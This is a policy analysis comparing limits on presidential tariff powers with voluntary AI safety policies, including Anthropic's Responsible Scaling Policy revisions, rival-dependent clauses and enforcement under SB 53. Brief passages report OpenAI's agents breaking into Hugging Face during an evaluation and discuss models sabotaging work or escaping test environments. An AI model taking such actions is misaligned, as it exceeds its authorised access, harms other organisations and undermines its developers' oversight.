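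Small businesses sued the day the tariffs began, arguing that the President was trying to reimpose duties the Supreme Court had already ruled illegal (Reuters, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs*, 2026). By 30 September, when the trade court heard the challenge, the plaintiffs were four businesses and 25 Democratic-led states. The judges questioned the tariffs' legal and factual basis (Reuters, *U.S. trade court probes Trump’s ‘forced labour’ tariffs*, 2026). The three, appointed by Trump, Obama and Biden, were to rule in writing (Knauth, *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump’s forced labor tariffs*, 2026), but no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

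The charge of pretext could matter more in this case than in the earlier ones, because courts review the USTR's decisions more closely than the President's. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped another agency, the Commerce Department, from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason was contrived. The businesses also argue that the investigation report behind the tariffs fails to meet the statute's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*. Trump did not need such a report under IEEPA, so they could not have made this argument against tariffs imposed under that law.

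The conditions on Section 301 delayed the tariff by five months, made the administration explain it, and perhaps kept the rates far below the 145% that China had faced. But importers still paid at least 10% on goods from almost everywhere, and more tariffs may come from the investigation into overproduction.

### How a second power weakens a cap

The delegation model can show how much a cap is worth when the delegate can use another law to avoid it. In the earlier example, the bias is 0.2 and the cap is 0.8. Suppose a second law lets the President set any tariff, but using it brings delay, paperwork and lawsuits. The President's loss from the cap is the square of the gap between 0.8 and the tariff the President wants, and the burden of using the second law is measured in the same units as that loss.

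A President who wants a tariff of 0.9 loses 0.1² = 0.01 under the cap. If using the second law also loses the President 0.01, any President who wants more than 0.9 will switch to it, which happens when the right tariff is above 0.7. The tariff is then 0.2 too high, as it would be without a cap. The cap therefore changes the tariff only when the right tariff is between 0.6 and 0.7. Congress's average loss is 0.038, compared with 0.040 without a cap and 0.029 with a cap that the President cannot avoid.

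| Cost of using the second law | President switches when the right tariff is above | Congress's average loss | Share of the cap's benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.040 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.038 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.035 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.031 | 84% |
| 0.16 | Never | 0.029 | All |

Congress may therefore gain more by making the easiest alternative harder to use than by tightening the cap on the first law. It also has to consider how its laws combine. A Section 301 investigation would normally leave a President without a tariff for months. Section 122 largely removed this drawback in 2026, because the temporary tariff lasted almost exactly as long as the administration needed to prepare the permanent one.

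### Trade deals that never reach Congress

Presidents can also avoid the conditions on trade agreements, because the duties that come with Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) apply only to agreements that a President submits under it. In *Trade's Mini-Deals* (2022), the legal scholar Kathleen Claussen counted 1,225 trade agreements that Presidents had made without putting them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service says such deals are increasingly common and calls the recent ones "hybrid" because their legal basis is mixed or uncertain. The executive may rely partly on the President's power to negotiate and partly on powers that Congress gave the USTR or other agencies for other purposes.

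Small deals cannot do everything that TPA does. All 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States made between 1985 and 2020 went to Congress, because abolishing most tariffs requires changes to American law. But a President who can raise tariffs alone can also offer to lower them again. The 2025 deals with the United Kingdom and the European Union relied partly on Trump's offers of relief from tariffs he had recently imposed. The emergency tariffs therefore weakened the conditions on trade agreements as well as those on tariffs.

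Courts have reached different results on such arrangements. In 1953 an appeals court invalidated an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, because the President had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down for investigating harmful food imports. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), another appeals court upheld a deal in which foreign steelmakers promised the American government to limit their exports, on the understanding that it would not impose mandatory limits. The majority reasoned that the promises were voluntary and unenforceable.

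The dissenting judge in the steel case thought the executive had bypassed the "comprehensive" rules, including procedural safeguards, that Congress had written for restricting imports. This seems to describe what happened accurately, since steel imports were meant to fall just as they would have under a formal quota. The decision suggests that a President is safer with an informal deal than with a binding one, even if both have the same effect. In December 2022 some members of the Senate Finance Committee complained to President Biden that using executive agreements for broad trade matters interfered with Congress's authority. The practice continued under Trump.

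### Using a model without releasing it

An AI developer can avoid a rule about public release by keeping the model inside the company. In their 2025 documents, OpenAI required safeguards before releasing High-capability models, and Google DeepMind required safety cases before release. Either company could still have used an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. As AI systems do more of this work, a developer loses less by leaving a model unreleased, so a veto over release constrains the developer less.

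In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research warned that companies might use their most capable systems to speed up their own research while outsiders knew little about it. Internal use can also harm other organisations directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a committee that only approved releases would have had no occasion to stop them.

Companies have good reasons to run a model before releasing it, and they can't test it otherwise. A rule about release is also the right one for some dangers. For example, a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can't use a model that only employees can access, unless someone steals it. Internal use matters much more for the danger that a model will sabotage the company's work or break out of its test environment.

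Some rules do cover models used inside the company, such as OpenAI's rules for models at the Critical level and SB 53's rules on summaries of internal risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some internal models, but they might omit a model that does nearly all of the research and still needs occasional human help, unless Anthropic chose to include it.

Companies can also be vague about what counts as a "release". In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so the label did little more than delay when Google had to report.

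### Judging one's own threshold

A developer that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can simply conclude that the rule does not apply. The President also decided for himself whether Section 122's conditions were met, but importers could at least ask a court whether a trade deficit was the kind of deficit that Congress meant.

Companies have sometimes judged against their own interests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, one of the levels in its policy that match safeguards to dangerous capabilities. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule this out. Letting a company make this judgment works well when it treats doubt as a reason for caution, which the policy's wording at the time encouraged.

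Less clear wording led to a dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that this one did not. According to Fortune, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

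OpenAI may have always intended the narrower meaning. But it had written the rule, interpreted it and assessed the model's autonomy, and it stood to lose from a different answer, like an importer deciding its own tariff case. The evidence on thresholds is uncertain enough that honest evaluators can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did in November over whether models had already crossed an early-warning line. That uncertainty makes a company's bad faith hard to prove, and it is also why someone other than the company should make the judgement.

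### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy many times since it published the first version in September 2023. In that version, the company committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

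In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

A smaller change in May 2025 shows how useful it is to be able to rewrite one's own conditions. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access who might steal the model. The original standard may have been unrealistic, because protecting a model from one's own engineers is very difficult. But Anthropic relaxed it about a week before activating that level for Claude Opus 4, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out.

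#### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. It replaced the old commitment with the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and it promises to report its progress on those goals. It must still delay a model in two situations, but both depend on what its competitors are doing.

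Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. It had also hoped that governments would turn such policies into binding rules, but that had mostly not happened. The science of evaluation had turned out to be less exact than Anthropic expected, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also thought that a single company could not achieve the security needed for the most capable models without government help. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

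Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and defined the required safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because outsiders can see when a company openly rewrites a promise, but may believe the promise still holds if the company interprets a threshold generously.

#### The critics' reply

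Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME the change showed that methods for assessing and controlling risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new Risk Reports may describe each increase in risk accurately without ever giving anyone a reason to stop.

Critics can also object that the old commitment was supposed to be hard to keep, since a promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might not pause with it, so its argument about acting alone would have been just as valid then. By 2026 the evidence about governments and rivals had changed, but the safeguards for the next levels were also proving very hard to build, which was exactly the situation the commitment was for.

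Keeping the promise could still have left the public worse off if a pause by one company would have left the most advanced models to its least careful rivals. But Anthropic judged that question itself and gained from the answer. Its board approved the change and only had to consult the trust.

#### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows looser safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system, at least in the April 2025 version. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar but vaguer clause.

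| Document | When the developer may do less | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Not specified |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not specified |
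| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The general commitment to pause no longer applies | Publish Risk Reports; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

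OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these, and the duty to announce an adjustment would at least alert outsiders. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is also a weak limit if the rival has hardly any safeguards. Each developer that relaxes its rules also gives the others a reason to relax theirs.

To make rewriting safeguards less convenient without preventing it, a board could require that any change loosening a safeguard take effect only after 90 days and exclude models already in training. TPA's notice period before signing is a similar delay. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but the old standard would have applied to Claude Opus 4.

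### Who could enforce a voluntary policy

The plaintiffs who defeated the emergency tariffs had two advantages. The President could not rewrite the statute, and importers had paid the tariff, so they could clearly show in court that it had injured them. Someone who wants to enforce a voluntary safety policy usually has neither advantage, because the company can rewrite the policy and, until something goes wrong, hardly anyone can show that a missing safeguard has harmed them.

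State attorneys general are in the best position to act. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its published framework. The developer may change the framework without outside approval, but it must report any material change by publishing it, with reasons, within 30 days. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also rely on the terms they negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, which the company cannot change by itself.

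California went further on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This argument does not seem to depend on what OpenAI had promised. If a court accepts it, a developer could not escape liability by weakening its policy beforehand or by pointing out that it never released the agents.

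Investors also have some power. Anthropic is a listed public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against the public interest. Stockholders can sue to enforce that duty if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, so few suits are likely to succeed. Investors can also sue over misleading statements about safety, but a company can avoid those suits by disclosing that it may drop a safeguard.

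All of these remedies are slow. The worldwide emergency tariffs lasted more than ten months before the Supreme Court ruled. Importers could then seek refunds, but refunds can't undo the damage from a catastrophe. A judge could order a company to stop before a final ruling, but would want strong evidence of imminent harm, and most of that evidence would be inside the company.

Lawsuits might also lead developers to promise less and write vaguer policies. A detailed policy shows which safeguards a developer thought necessary, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that an accident was foreseeable. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum safeguards in law, so that developers could not lower their legal risk by promising less.
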